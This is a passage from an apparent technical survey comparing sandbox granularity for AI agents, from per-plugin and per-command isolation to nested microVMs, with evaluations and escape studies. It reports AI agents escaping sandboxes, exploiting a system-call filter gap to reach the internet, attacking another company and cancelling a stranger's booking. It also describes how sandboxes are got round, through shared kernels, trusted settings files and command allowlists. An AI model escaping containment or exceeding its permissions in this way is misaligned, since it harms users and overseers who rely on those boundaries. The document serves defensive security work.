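| Several apps | 20 | 30.3 s | 65.3 s |
| Several apps collaborating | 21 | 24.7 s | 49.3 s |

Queries that used several apps took about twice as long, and these most resemble the work current agents do. Nearly all the extra time went to planning and fetching stored data, because each spoke's model has to make its own plan. For a sample of the queries, the model bills were 1.85 times as high. The test granted every permission automatically, so the timings leave out the seconds a person would spend reading dialogs. However, a finished product could be faster, because Wu and colleagues had not optimized the prototype and started every spoke from scratch.

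After MCP appeared in late 2024, many plugins became programs that ran on the user's machine, often with all of the user's permissions. Later designs, such as AgentBound and Microsoft's Wassette, focus on what those programs can access. Both leave the agent with one model and one shared context, which avoids most of IsolateGPT's overhead but gives up its protection against text from one app influencing how the agent uses another.

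### AgentBound: a permission list for each plugin

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) takes its model from Android, where an app declares which parts of the phone it needs. Each MCP server comes with a manifest, a short file that lists the kinds of access the server needs, such as reading files, writing files or connecting to the network. Another kind is reading environment variables, which are settings that a program receives when it starts and that often hold secrets.

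A manifest lists the general kinds of access a server may be given. When the agent starts the server, the user narrows each entry to a specific permission, such as one folder or one web address. AgentBound aborts the run if the agent requests a kind of access that the manifest does not list. A Docker container then enforces the permissions without any change to the server's code. The container holds only the folders and variables that the user approved, and its firewall drops traffic to any unapproved address.

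The developer would approve the tracker plugin's access to one website and one environment variable, which holds the token. The plugin could not open the project folder, and a flaw in it would not expose the developer's other keys.

Few developers would write manifests for a system nobody uses yet, so Bühler and colleagues built a generator in which language models read a server's source code and draft the manifest. They ran it on 296 of the most popular MCP servers. According to the drafts, 83.1% of the servers needed outgoing network access, 79.6% needed to read environment variables and 74.1% needed to read files. Because so many servers need the same three permissions, the general entries rule out little. Most of the protection has to come from the specific folders and addresses, which the user has to choose well.

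Bühler and colleagues report an accuracy of 80.9% for the generator, but this figure rests on very few replies. They sent manifests to the developers of 96 servers, and 74% never answered. Their percentages work out to 17 manifests accepted, 4 rejected and 4 still under discussion, and 80.9% is 17 out of 21. The developers reviewed only the general entries, not the specific permissions. One developer made the useful objection that a server should get only the variables it uses, which is how AgentBound's second step works. Another said that his server only called web services and had no need to read files.

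In a second, more informative check, two of the researchers wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers and compared them with the generator's. The two versions agreed on about 96% of individual entries, but that figure includes obvious cases, such as a database plugin not needing the microphone. Whole manifests matched for 28 of the 48 servers. In most of the mismatches, the generator had left out something that the researcher had included. Because AgentBound denies whatever a manifest omits, such an omission would usually break a plugin rather than expose data.

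Bühler and colleagues began their security tests with a plugin they wrote to steal a private login key. Without restrictions, it sent the key out. With the network blocked, it could read the key but not send it, and with the full set of rules it couldn't read the key either. They then tried 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. Going by their account of each one, AgentBound stopped eight, missed five, and stopped some of the attacks in another that combined several. The ones it stopped included a mapping plugin that tried to contact a server other than Google's, and plugins that tried to access private files or run commands.

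The missed attacks show what a container can't control. In one, a time-zone plugin got the agent to divert cryptocurrency transfers that a different plugin was making. Every program stayed within its permissions. The attack worked through text that the model read, which a container doesn't filter, so a defense would have to check the transfer itself, for instance against a list of approved recipients. In another, an attacker misused a database that the server was meant to access. Bühler and colleagues accept both limits. They exclude attacks that change only the model's reasoning or answers, and they say that access control can't stop misuse of access that a server legitimately has.

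AgentBound would not have stopped the ride-hailing attack in IsolateGPT, because the malicious app needed no file or network access beyond its own. Data can also leave a well-confined plugin through its ordinary replies. Tan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-SandboxScan*, planted recognizable test strings in the files, settings and inputs of 33 real MCP servers and called some of their tools. In 12 cases, a planted string appeared in output that the model would read. They don't count these as vulnerabilities, since some servers were just repeating their input in an error message. But once a secret is in the shared context, the agent can pass it to any other plugin. The MCPHunt benchmark measures this kind of spread.

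AgentBound adds little delay. Across five servers, the container added between about 90 and 430 milliseconds to start-up, depending on the server and the operating system, excluding the time to download and install the server. After that, common operations such as reading a file took an extra 0.6 milliseconds on average on a Mac and 0.29 on Linux. A server normally starts once and stays up for the whole session, so few users would notice. Users probably lose more time to approvals, because folders that change from one run to the next need fresh approval every time. The researchers did not measure how well people make those decisions.

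### A separate policy for each command

A plugin's container keeps the same rules for as long as it runs. That suits an issue tracker, but shell commands differ in the permissions they require. Installing a package requires network access and permission to write files. The test run that follows may need neither, and it will execute untrusted code.

*Sandlock* attaches a policy to each command. It starts a new process and applies the rules before the command runs. The Linux kernel enforces the rules that can be set in advance, such as which folders the command may read. A supervisor process outside the sandbox decides matters that depend on what the command tries to do, such as which host it contacts. The supervisor can also tighten the rules while the command is running, for example by removing network access when an installer finishes and the tests begin.

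The network rules can be narrower than a list of hosts. Sandlock can allow a command to read pages from a documentation site but not post to it, which is useful because many websites accept both harmless and harmful requests at the same address. For encrypted traffic, this works only if the sandboxed program accepts a certificate that lets Sandlock inspect the connection; otherwise the rules cover only the address. Sandlock can also hold back a command's file changes until the command finishes, then keep or discard them. According to its documentation, *sandlock-cli 0.8.3*, a dry run lists the files that a command would add, alter or delete without changing the real folder.

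To address the lethal trifecta, *Sandlock* proposes splitting a task into stages with different permissions and connecting them with pipes, which carry the output of one program to the next. One stage can read private data but has no network access, while another has network access but receives only what comes through the pipe. The kernel enforces this split even if an attacker takes over a stage. But the kernel doesn't check what passes through the pipe, so a compromised stage can still feed misleading data to the next one. The developer also has to divide the work sensibly, and many tasks don't divide neatly. To fix the bug in the running example, the agent has to read a stranger's report and the private code together.

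Sandlock is fast enough to make this practical. It adds about 5 milliseconds to a command, while the paper lists start-up times of about 100 milliseconds for Firecracker and about 300 for Docker, a difference that would add up over 200 calls. Python, Node.js and the common build and test tools that the researchers tried all ran once they had access to their temporary folders.

The evidence that Sandlock is secure is much thinner. Its evaluation consists of ten checks, such as whether a command can read a file outside its permitted folders. Sandlock passed all ten, which shows that the rules work as written but not how well they withstand an attack. Kernel flaws are out of scope because the sandboxed command uses the host's kernel. For hostile customers sharing a machine, a microVM "remains the right answer", according to the paper.

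Landstrip, a smaller tool by the developer Jarkko Sakkinen, also works command by command. Sakkinen likes this approach because the system can reconsider the policy before each command and ask the user about it. According to its documentation, *landstrip 0.16.9*, the tool reports a blocked action along with a permission that would allow it. This helps users fix a policy that is too strict, but it also makes it easy to approve something without thinking. When another developer asked whether the kernel feature behind Landstrip left too much unchecked, Sakkinen said only that it suited his own use.

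Putting a new sandbox around each command achieves little if the rules never change. Claude Code and Codex both confine shell commands, but if every command may read the same folders and use the same network, a malicious test has the same access as the installer that ran before it. The benefit comes from giving different commands different rules, which someone has to choose. *Sandlock* points out that an agent's commands aren't known in advance, so it leaves the choice to the program that runs the agent, which has access to the model's current tool call and the outcome of the previous step. This is sensible, but that program then has to choose the right rules many times in a session. If it lets the model propose them, the agent helps set its own limits.

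### WebAssembly tools

Process sandboxes start with a program that can do whatever its user can, then remove permissions. WebAssembly instead starts with no access and adds permissions as they are granted. WASI's *Security*, the official guide to what such programs may access, calls this deny-by-default. If the developer forgets a rule, the tool has too little access instead of too much.

Microsoft's *Introducing Wassette* (2025) applies this to agents. Wassette is an MCP server that downloads WebAssembly tools and runs each one in its own sandbox. In Microsoft's demonstration, a user asks GitHub Copilot to summarize a web page with a newly installed fetching tool. The tool can't reach any website yet, so Copilot first asks the user to let the tool connect to that page's domain. If the tool turned out to be malicious, it would have trouble sending data anywhere else.

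An operator can also set the rules in a file. The example in Microsoft's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* lets a single tool read and write one workspace folder, read one settings file and contact one web service. This is very close to the rule that decodebytes said a VM could not express.

Wassette's permissions can also change during a session, through built-in tools that grant or revoke access. In the demonstration, Copilot calls these tools and the user confirms. Microsoft says agents sometimes need prompting to do this and suggests telling them to "please fix the permission errors". This is safe as long as a person considers each grant. If an operator lets the agent call the granting tools without confirmation, the agent controls the sandbox's rules.

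The main obstacle to isolating plugins with WebAssembly is a shortage of tools that can run in it. Microsoft acknowledges that developers have to rewrite existing MCP servers before Wassette can run them, and calls this a significant change in how they write software of this kind. Tan and colleagues' auditing tool can run plugins in WebAssembly, but it mostly had to run the ordinary versions of servers on the public market. They conclude that broad coverage with strong containment still needs an operating-system sandbox. WebAssembly therefore suits new, small tools such as a web fetcher better than an agent's whole collection of plugins.

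### What the tests take for granted

Wu and colleagues assume that the language model and the system hosting it are trustworthy, but that an attacker may trick the model with a prompt injection. Bühler and colleagues likewise write that the agent is "assumed to behave as intended" but can still be manipulated. *Sandlock* treats the commands that a model generates as untrusted but trusts the program that runs the agent and sets the policies. These assumptions are reasonable for testing whether a bad plugin or command can harm the rest of the system, but they mean that none of the three evaluations includes an agent that is itself trying to escape.

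Both university teams tested agents that followed instructions an attacker had written beforehand. Those tests only partly cover an agent with its own reasons to get around a restriction. Such an agent could try something, read the error message and try something else, and could spread the attempt over many calls that each look harmless.

Some of the protections also depend on the agent's honesty. IsolateGPT warns the user when a request departs from the hub's plan, but a language model writes that plan. A dishonest model could include a request for the email app to fetch a sensitive file, and the warning would not appear. In AgentBound, the agent reads the manifest, asks the user to approve specific permissions and launches the container. The container would still restrict the plugin, but a dishonest agent could request access to a broader folder than the task requires and give a plausible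 reason.

A hostile agent might not need to defeat any of these boundaries. Even if the developer isolates the tracker plugin perfectly, so that no other tool can read its token, the agent can still open the private source code with the file editor and post it on the public tracker through the plugin. Both tools' permissions allow these actions.

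## The case for nesting one boundary inside another

In the bug-fixing example, a microVM around the whole agent protects the developer's laptop, and a compartment around the tracker plugin protects the plugin's token. To nest the two, the developer runs the agent in a microVM and, inside it, gives the shell, the fetcher and the plugin separate compartments with different permissions. If a malicious test script gets past the inner boundaries through a kernel flaw, the outer boundary still protects the laptop.

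Docker and *Sandlock* argue for different granularities, but both acknowledge threats that their own boundary doesn't cover.

### Advice from the NCSC and CoSAI

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published advice on autonomous agents on August 20, 2026, after several incidents in which agents took unauthorized actions. Formal guidance will replace this interim advice (Mascellino, 2026, *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*). The NCSC says agents should always run in a sandbox, according to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*. Because an agent might find and exploit a weakness in that sandbox, the agency encourages organizations to use several layers of isolation and check their configuration regularly.

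The NCSC doesn't expect equally strong isolation everywhere. Its scale for compute isolation runs from sharing a machine with other workloads to dedicated hardware. A separate four-level scale for networks runs from unrestricted access to no outside connection, with the model hosted locally. Before choosing levels, an organization decides how much autonomy the agent needs and how much risk it will accept.

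The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI, 2026), an industry group, recommends operating-system rules for files and networks as the base layer, with gVisor or microVMs added for workloads where a shared kernel is too risky. For developers who run agents on their own machines, it considers a process sandbox the practical minimum. It also recommends a policy check, outside the agent's reach, on every tool call, file access, network request and new process. For coding agents, NVIDIA similarly recommends sandboxing the whole development environment and everything it starts, and using virtualization to separate the sandbox's kernel from the host's.

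CoSAI distinguishes containment from authority, which is what an agent may do with access it already has. In August 2026, an agent booking a gym class canceled a stranger's reservation through a booking service it had permission to use. CoSAI argues that no isolation boundary would have stopped this. The permission would have had to specify whose reservations the agent could change.

### A nested configuration in practice

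The security company CrowdStrike runs agents that look for software flaws and try to exploit them, so it has good reason to expect escape attempts. CrowdStrike's *Secure Agent Harness Execution* describes four boundaries, one inside another. From the outside in, they are:

1. **Network.** The agent runs on a separate network segment. A firewall blocks all egress except to named destinations, such as the model's provider, and proxies inspect and log what goes out.
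2. **Virtual machine.** Each agent loop has its own VM, never on an employee's workstation. Staff can inspect the VM and restore it to an earlier state.
3. **Containers.** Inside the VM, containers separate the agent's work, and any software under test, from the program that runs the agent. A filter limits their system calls.
4. **Process sandbox.** A tool called ward restricts the agent's process to particular folders and network addresses. Nobody can widen the rules for a process once it has started. A proxy adds credentials to outgoing requests, so the agent's process never has them.

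A further check examines each call to an MCP plugin, including its arguments and the amount of data involved. Another examines each shell command and allows it, refuses it or asks a person, and refuses if nobody answers. CrowdStrike also caps the agent's running time, spending and number of calls.

Suppose the malicious test script ran in this system. The command check would probably let it start, because the agent's command to run the tests would look ordinary. The script would not find the tracker's token, because the proxy holds it. If the script tried to contact its author, ward would refuse the connection. If it got past ward by exploiting the VM's kernel, it would still face the firewall outside the VM.

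The check on plugin calls could also make it harder for the agent to post private code on the public tracker, for example by restricting the plugin to one issue and limiting comment length, although a short password would still fit within the limit.

CrowdStrike reports that none of its offensive agents has escaped. That is encouraging, but the company doesn't give the number of attempts or say how often an inner layer failed and an outer one contained the agent. It also says some layers may be inactive in a given experiment, so the record doesn't show that all of them are necessary.

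### What a second layer is worth

Suppose, for illustration, that an escape attempt defeats the outer layer 1% of the time and the inner layer 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, both layers fail in 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.1% of attempts, a tenth of the outer layer's failure rate.

That calculation uses the inner layer's overall failure rate. The rate that matters is how often the inner layer fails in the cases where the outer one does:

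P(both fail) = P(outer fails) × P(inner fails, given that outer fails)

If whatever defeats the outer layer always defeats the inner one too, the last term is 100%, both layers fail in 1% of attempts, and the inner layer adds nothing. If half of the outer layer's 1,000 failures have such a common cause, the inner layer fails in all 500 of those and in about 50 of the other 500, so both layers fail in 0.55% of attempts. Halving the inner layer's failure rate in the other 500 would only reduce the total to about 0.53%, so removing the common cause would help far more.

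Real figures are hard to find. CrowdStrike gives no failure rates. SandboxEscapeBench tests how well models escape containers, but an operator can't work out from one layer's rate how often two layers will fail together.

An agent can also try more than once. The next table keeps the invented rates of 1% and 10%, and assumes that the layers fail independently and every attempt is equally likely to succeed.

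| What the agent has to get through | Chance of getting out within 200 attempts |
| :- | :- |
| The outer layer only | 87% |
| Both layers in a single attempt | 18% |
| The inner layer, then the outer one in later attempts | 85% |

The last row is the worrying one. If an agent gets out of a container in call 10 and the container stays up, the agent is still out in call 11 and can start on the VM. The inner layer has then done little more than delay it by about ten attempts. (Real attempts aren't this regular. A badly configured sandbox may fail every time, and a sound one may never fail.)

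The inner layer is much more useful if someone notices when it fails and then stops the agent. CoSAI therefore recommends alerts for blocked actions and for any attempt to change the sandbox's settings, with the records stored where the agent can't alter them. It notes that Anthropic discovered incidents in its own security tests only by reviewing 141,006 past runs, and that the affected outside organizations hadn't noticed anything either.

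### Why layers fail together

The most obvious common cause of failure is a shared kernel. CrowdStrike describes its layers as independent, but the containers, the system-call filter and ward all rely on the kernel of the same VM. The company says the container and VM layers deal with kernel exploits. The filter might block the system call that an exploit needs, but if it doesn't, the containers fail along with ward, which leaves only two of the four nested boundaries, the VM and the network.

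*Steerability via constraints* (Winninger, 2026) describes a prototype for running coding agents on a laptop. Agents usually run in a VM with a fresh disk layer for each session, but work that needs the graphics processor runs in a container, which Winninger treats as the weaker boundary. In the container, the agent runs as an unprivileged user with read-only system files and at most 200 processes, and it can use the graphics processor only during the session.

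Whether the agent runs in the VM or the container, the laptop's firewall forces its traffic through one proxy with an allowlist. The VM runs the agent on a different kernel from the firewall, but the container runs it on the same one, so an attacker who took over that kernel could also turn off the firewall.

The proxy is another shared point of failure. The two environments are alternatives, not nested, but a flaw in the proxy or a careless allowlist entry affects both. The allowlist includes GitHub and Hugging Face, where anyone can publish, and the proxy can't tell a download from an upload because it doesn't look inside encrypted traffic. Adding a container inside the VM wouldn't help if its traffic left through the same proxy. A shared proxy was also the way out in OpenAI's July 2026 incident.

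Shared credentials can defeat the separation between layers, because an attacker who steals a password in one layer can use it to enter the others. CoSAI says a permanent database password and a reusable network key made the damage worse at Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents attacked. It recommends issuing a new credential for each task and revoking it when the task ends. In CrowdStrike's design, the proxy that holds the credentials appears to run in the same VM as the agent, so a kernel flaw could expose them. To limit the harm, CrowdStrike gives its test environments only test credentials that it can revoke immediately.

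The NCSC's advice would remove some of these connections. Mascellino reports that the agency wants organizations, where they can, to separate the agent, its supporting infrastructure and the service that runs the model. A proxy on another machine doesn't fail just because the agent's kernel does.

### More layers to configure

The main objection to nesting is that every layer adds settings to get wrong, and layers can interfere with each other. Winninger's firewall blocks the agent from all private network addresses, which also cut it off from the proxy because the proxy has a private address. Winninger had to add an exception for the container, a matching opening for the VM, and a script to remove both afterwards. This fix is riskier than the original conflict, which did no harm beyond blocking legitimate traffic. An exception that is slightly too broad causes no error, so the developer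 might never notice it.

CoSAI describes a test of nine frontier models in a sandbox that combined file restrictions, container network isolation and a system-call filter. Some of the models found a gap in the filter and then reached the internet through the connection to the model's provider. A warning about the mistake that left this gap had been in the Linux kernel's documentation for a decade. CoSAI concludes that operators should treat even the connection to the model as a possible way out.

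CoSAI answers the objection by recommending that a script check, before each run, that the sandbox blocks the network access and files it is supposed to block. CrowdStrike tests its controls automatically and applies one set of rules to all its agents. Teams may tighten those rules but not relax them. If ward can't load its configuration, the run stops instead of continuing with an empty set of rules.

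Nested layers take some care to test, though, because a failed test request shows only that at least one layer blocked it. A broken inner layer can go unnoticed for months behind a working outer one. The operator has to test each layer with the others off or check which layer logged the refusal.

With tests like these, a VM and a separately enforced network boundary seem well worth their extra settings because they fail for different reasons. A third or fourth mechanism on the same kernel is harder to justify as protection against escape, but it may still be worth having for another purpose, such as keeping the test script away from the token.

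### Isolation by trust tier

Separate compartments for every plugin add the most settings. Jiang and colleagues raise a possible middle course between one sandbox per session and one per skill, which is to vary the sandbox according to how far the operator trusts the skill. They propose four tiers:

| Tier | What the skill can do |
| :- | :- |
| 1 | Show the agent its name and description |
| 2 | Give the agent instructions to read |
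| 3 | Act, with approval for each action or inside a tight sandbox |
| 4 | Act without individual approvals, within preset limits |

An untrusted skill starts in tier 1. It can move up from tier 3 to tier 4 by behaving well over many uses, and a single violation should move it down. Tier 2 is less safe than it looks because instructions can lead the agent to use its other tools, so the system has to block tool use while the agent reads them.

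*Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) applies a similar idea to plugins. In its design, every MCP server runs in a container or VM, but an organization can keep trusted servers on the user's machine and put untrusted ones on remote infrastructure. Docker and Anthropic are less strict about local plugins.

Operators can also choose the level of isolation based on what an agent does. Janet Kuo, quoted in Superuser, argues that agents that run generated code or use the network need their own kernel, while an ordinary container may be enough for an agent that only summarizes text.

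Suppose a hypothetical agent has 12 plugins. If they all share one sandbox, 66 pairs of plugins could interfere with each other. Giving each plugin its own sandbox leaves no such pairs, but somebody has to maintain 12 sets of rules. Grouping the plugins into three tiers of four leaves 18 pairs and needs only three sets of rules.

This works only if the operator sorts the plugins well, and a plugin's good record is weak evidence that it is safe. Errico and colleagues describe an unofficial email plugin with 1,500 weekly downloads that began copying users' messages to an attacker after an update in September 2025. They recommend vetting every new version as thoroughly as the first, which means a plugin shouldn't automatically keep its tier after an update.

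Sorting by reputation also puts the most valuable secrets together. The issue-tracker plugin might come from a well-known company and qualify for the top tier, alongside the plugins for email and cloud storage. A flaw in any one of them could give an attacker the tokens of all three. A safer arrangement would give each plugin that holds a credential its own compartment and use tiers for the rest.

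## Whether smaller boundaries leave less to attack

Advocates of large and small boundaries first disagree about attack surface. If the whole bug-fixing agent runs in a microVM, the developer has one boundary to inspect, with few openings to the laptop. If each tool has its own compartment, a malicious test script can't send anything to the issue-tracker plugin, but the developer has several boundaries to inspect and new software connecting them.

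For each boundary, the table lists what a malicious program inside it can send input to on the other side, and what somebody has to write or configure.

| Unit | On the far side | To write or configure |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Whole agent, in a VM | The hypervisor, the program that imitates devices, the network proxy, shared folders | One set of rules for files, network and credentials |
| Whole agent, in a container or process sandbox | The host's kernel, the network proxy, shared folders | The same |
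| Executed code | The kernel or hypervisor, as above, and the agent loop, which reads the results | The same, plus separate rules for the tools left outside |
| Plugin | The kernel or hypervisor under its compartment, the agent loop, any broker that connects plugins | Rules for each plugin, and the broker |
| Call | Usually the host's kernel, and the supervisor that applies the policy | Rules for each kind of call, and the program that picks them |

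### Measuring the far side

The first two rows differ only in technology, but are still hard to compare. *SideKernel* uses a microVM so that an attacker has to get through the program that runs the virtual machine before reaching the host. The paper considers containers weaker, but does not rank microVMs against the process sandbox built into macOS, because the answer depends on the threat and would need its own study.

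In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) compared the isolation software under five sandbox products. They ran the same small Python job 100 times in each and recorded which system calls the isolation software made to the host. They also counted the flaws published in the two years to May 2026 that could let code cross into the host.

| Isolation software | Type | Different host system calls | Published escape-type flaws |
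| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Cloud Hypervisor | MicroVM | 8 | 1 |
| Firecracker | MicroVM | 13 | 2 |
| libkrun | MicroVM | 25 | 0 |
| gVisor | Second kernel | 41 | 0 |
| runc | Container | 62 | 4 |

Containers do worst in both columns, as expected, but the columns rank the other systems differently. Firecracker made few system calls, and its filter was the tightest that Andronchik and Lokhmakov could measure, permitting 55 calls against gVisor's 84. Yet both of Firecracker's published flaws were escape flaws, and none of gVisor's three were. Their explanation is that a small attack surface limits which code an attacker can reach, but not how many bugs that code has.

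These totals are so small that one more discovery could change the order. The counts also depend on how hard people have looked for flaws. libkrun has no published flaws, but it also has no public program of automated testing, so Andronchik and Lokhmakov treat its safety as unmeasured. The Linux kernel had about 3,500 published flaws in the same two years. A container is exposed to every one that an ordinary program can trigger, while gVisor prevents programs from reaching most of them.

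The products built on this software sometimes undid its protections. The container product ran its containers with elevated privileges, which switched off Docker's usual system-call filter. Customers could not add five of the seven extra protections in the study without changing the product's source code. Two of the three microVM products installed hypervisor software that was more than a year old and lacked the latest fixes for flaws that could let code escape. An operator who picks the strongest technology and never updates it may be less secure than one with a well-maintained container. Updates also matter for small boundaries, because if each plugin's maker supplied its own sandbox, each sandbox would have its own update schedule.

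### What dividing the agent adds

*MCP-38* (2026), a catalog of threats to MCP systems, supports the case for small boundaries by pointing out that anyone who manipulates an agent gains the combined abilities of all the tools the agent has loaded. A malicious program in its own compartment gets only the abilities available in that compartment.

But the compartments still have to work together, and every connection between them accepts input from a program that might be hostile. Researchers who divide ordinary software into compartments have repeatedly run into this problem. *Assessing the Impact of Interface Vulnerabilities in Compartmentalized Software* (2022) describes how they moved from isolating libraries to single files and even functions. Almost all the modern frameworks it examined focused on separating the compartments' memory and neglected the connections. A compromised compartment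 could then send corrupted data through a legitimate connection and make the trusted side misuse its own access. A later review, *SoK: Software Compartmentalization* (2024), calls it a widespread misconception that securing these connections can be left to others.

Developers can get this right. *Compartmentalization-Aware Automated Program Repair* (2026) lists web browsers, web servers and an operating system among the compartmentalized software in everyday use. Agent tools also have one advantage over the software in those studies. They mostly exchange structured messages instead of sharing memory, and a program can easily reject a message in the wrong format. It is harder to check whether the user would want a correctly formatted request carried out.

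Per-call designs rely on these connections the most. In *Sandlock*, the code that adjusts the rules for a running command has to read that command's system calls. The command is untrusted, so this code is part of the attack surface. Sandlock needs no administrator rights, which should limit the damage from a flaw in this code to the user's own account, but on a developer's laptop that account holds most of what is worth stealing.

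Small boundaries also tend to accumulate exceptions. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, Claude Code's command sandbox is off until the user turns it on, and Claude can ask to rerun a command without it. Helper programs that Claude Code starts by itself, such as one that fills in a status line, run with the user's full access.

The sandbox's rules also don't apply to tools outside it. If the developer blocks sandboxed commands from reading the file that contains the tracker's token, the agent's file-reading tool can still open it. A list of permitted websites for shell commands doesn't restrict the web fetcher either. Anthropic documents this clearly, but a developer who configures only the sandbox could easily think the token was safe.

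A single boundary around the whole agent would apply to all these tools at once, but it too needs a fair amount of specialized, security-critical code. The credential proxy in *Tracekit Box*, for example, has to limit each credential to one part of a request, block it anywhere else in the traffic it can read, and remove it from replies.

### Coverage in IronClaw and NemoClaw

A boundary has no effect on a tool that runs outside it. Pirch and colleagues tested this on four personal agents that users can extend with add-ons. OpenClaw, the most popular, has no sandbox by default. IronClaw reimplements OpenClaw with security as the main goal, and Nanobot is a deliberately small alternative. NVIDIA's NemoClaw runs the whole, unmodified OpenClaw agent inside a container with restricted file access and filtered network traffic.

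IronClaw has finer boundaries than NemoClaw. When the agent calls a tool directly, the tool runs in a WebAssembly sandbox that can reach only the workspace and a list of permitted addresses. Tools that the agent calls through an MCP server don't run in such a sandbox. If the bug-fixing agent worked this way, the sandbox could confine its file editor but not its issue-tracker plugin, which holds the token and reads text from strangers. NemoClaw avoids most of this problem by enclosing everything.

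Pirch and colleagues ran 16 attacks on each agent in its recommended configuration and counted an attack as successful if it worked within three attempts. Five of the attacks tested the sandbox by trying to change the agent's program or settings, or to read its hidden instructions, environment variables or stored credentials. Two tested the network limits.

| Agent | Sandbox attacks that succeeded | Network attacks that succeeded | All attacks that succeeded |
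| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| OpenClaw | 5 of 5 | 2 of 2 | 16 of 16 |
| IronClaw | 1 of 5 | 2 of 2 | 7 of 12 |
| Nanobot | 0 of 5 | 2 of 2 | 7 of 15 |
| NemoClaw | 1 of 5 | 1 of 2 | 11 of 16 |

(The totals leave out attacks that made no sense for an agent because it lacked the feature in question.)

Sandboxes of either size protected the host's credentials and the agent's own program, but the boundary around the whole agent was better at restricting network access. Only NemoClaw, of the four, stopped the agent from fetching an arbitrary web page. IronClaw did not, despite having an allowlist for its tools. Pirch and colleagues don't trace this failure to a particular gap, but they warn that an attacker can get around a restriction on one channel by using another.

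NemoClaw's high total comes largely from attacks between users or between add-ons, all of which took place inside its boundary. IronClaw did not do much better against those attacks, so its finer sandboxes don't explain its lower total. The lower total is partly due to IronClaw having fewer features.

The result for Nanobot fits neither side's argument well. Nanobot, whose core loop has fewer than 6,000 lines of code, stopped all five sandbox attacks with an ordinary process sandbox. That sandbox is off by default, so the researchers had to enable it. The four agents differ in too many ways to settle the question of granularity, but the results suggest that complete coverage and simple code matter at least as much.

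### Files that programs outside the sandbox trust

*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026), published by Pillar Security in July 2026, reports seven findings from several months of work on four coding agents: Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In almost every case, the agent wrote a file it was allowed to write, and a trusted program outside the sandbox later acted on that file, so the agent didn't have to break the sandbox.

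They sort the findings into four classes:

- **Lists of forbidden actions.** The sandbox permitted everything except what its designers had thought to block, and an operating system has too many features for such a list to be complete.
- **Project settings that work as code.** Programs on the host acted automatically on settings files that the agent could edit.
- **Commands approved by name.** The agent could run certain commands without approval because their names sounded harmless, whatever those commands went on to do.
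- **Privileged services outside the sandbox.** The agent could send requests to a background program that had more access than the agent did.

Pillar lists five of the seven findings as fixed, including one that affected Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI together. OpenAI paid a reward for another. Google accepted the two in Antigravity as valid but lowered their severity because they were hard to exploit, and it did not patch them, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*. Google reasoned that the user first has to trust a malicious project or fall for a trick. That is true, but developers often download strangers' projects, and an agent that reads everything in a project makes a hidden instruction more likely to take effect.

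Pillar sells software that monitors what agents do on company computers, and it didn't report how many attacks failed, so its study can't show how common these weaknesses are. Still, the vendors accepted the findings, and similar problems turned up in products from three companies.

Cohen and colleagues conclude that an agent's blast radius includes everything it can write that the host later trusts. A count of system calls misses this part of the attack surface. The researchers didn't repeat the attacks under other designs, so the next table is an inference from the four classes.

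| Class of failure | A boundary around the whole agent | Smaller boundaries |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Lists of forbidden actions | A VM helps, because the host's features are absent unless someone connects them | Help if each tool starts with no access; otherwise there are more lists to maintain |
| Project settings that work as code | Helps if the programs that act on the files are inside too, or if the agent edits a private copy | Help if most tools can't write those files |
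| Commands approved by name | Helps, because no command needs to leave the sandbox | Help if the rules limit what a command can do, whatever its name |
| Privileged services outside | Helps if the VM has its own copy of the service | Help if only the tool that needs the service can contact it |

Large boundaries do better in the third row. An agent needs a list of safe commands only if some commands run outside the sandbox or without a check. In a design like Docker's, every command stays in the microVM, so nobody has to decide which ones are harmless. Docker also puts a private copy of its own software inside each microVM, which is the kind of arrangement needed in the last row.

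The second row is the hardest for every design. A boundary around only the shell leaves out the code editor and its extensions, each of which may act on files that the shell has changed. This supports NVIDIA's advice to sandbox the entire development environment. Unlike a plain shared folder, a per-call design could let the test runner read the project's settings files but not change them, or hold back the changes until someone has looked at them. However, fixing a bug sometimes requires editing those files.

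Some of Pillar's advice applies at any granularity. It recommends starting from no access and adding permissions, and asking the user before an agent creates or changes anything the host runs automatically. It also recommends running helper programs under the same rules as the agent where possible, and recording which files the agent wrote and which came from the user, so that other programs can treat them differently.

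### A separate process is not a restricted one

A plugin that follows MCP usually runs as its own process, so the operating system keeps its memory separate from the agent's. This is at most partial per-plugin isolation, because a plugin on the user's machine normally starts with all of the user's file permissions and keeps them regardless of its description. When the user approves a call to "read the project's history", the approval lets the call run, but nothing outside the plugin confines it to the project.

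In *My Credentials, Please*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) cataloged 21,097 MCP servers from nine public registries. They selected the open-source ones that run locally and were able to start and classify 4,806 of them. Of these, 787 (16.4%) could handle files even though their main purpose was something else. Huang and colleagues treat that figure only as a first screening, since a plugin that remembers things between sessions has a good reason to save files.

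A scan of the source code, partly by a language model, returned results for 4,292 servers and flagged possible flaws in 2,818 of them, or 65.7%. These are suspicions, too. To confirm a case, the researchers planted a fake secret outside the area that a tool should need, then ran three tests:

1. They sent the tool a malicious request without a sandbox, to see whether it would reveal the secret.
2. They sent it an ordinary request inside a sandbox, to check that it still worked.
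3. They repeated the malicious request inside the sandbox, to check that the secret stayed hidden.

They confirmed 150 cases this way, most of them by finding the exact text of the planted secret in the reply. They sent 13 reports to developers, including two about a plugin that Anthropic publishes for working with code repositories. Updates have since fixed both problems.

The study used nono, the sandbox that decodebytes promotes, so it gives some independent support to the argument for rules about individual files. In all 150 cases, limiting the plugin's file access stopped the leak without breaking the ordinary request. But Huang and colleagues counted a case only if it passed all three tests, so the study can't show how often a sandbox would fail or break a plugin. They also had to infer what each tool should be allowed to read, partly with a language model, and didn't measure how accurate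 those inferences were.

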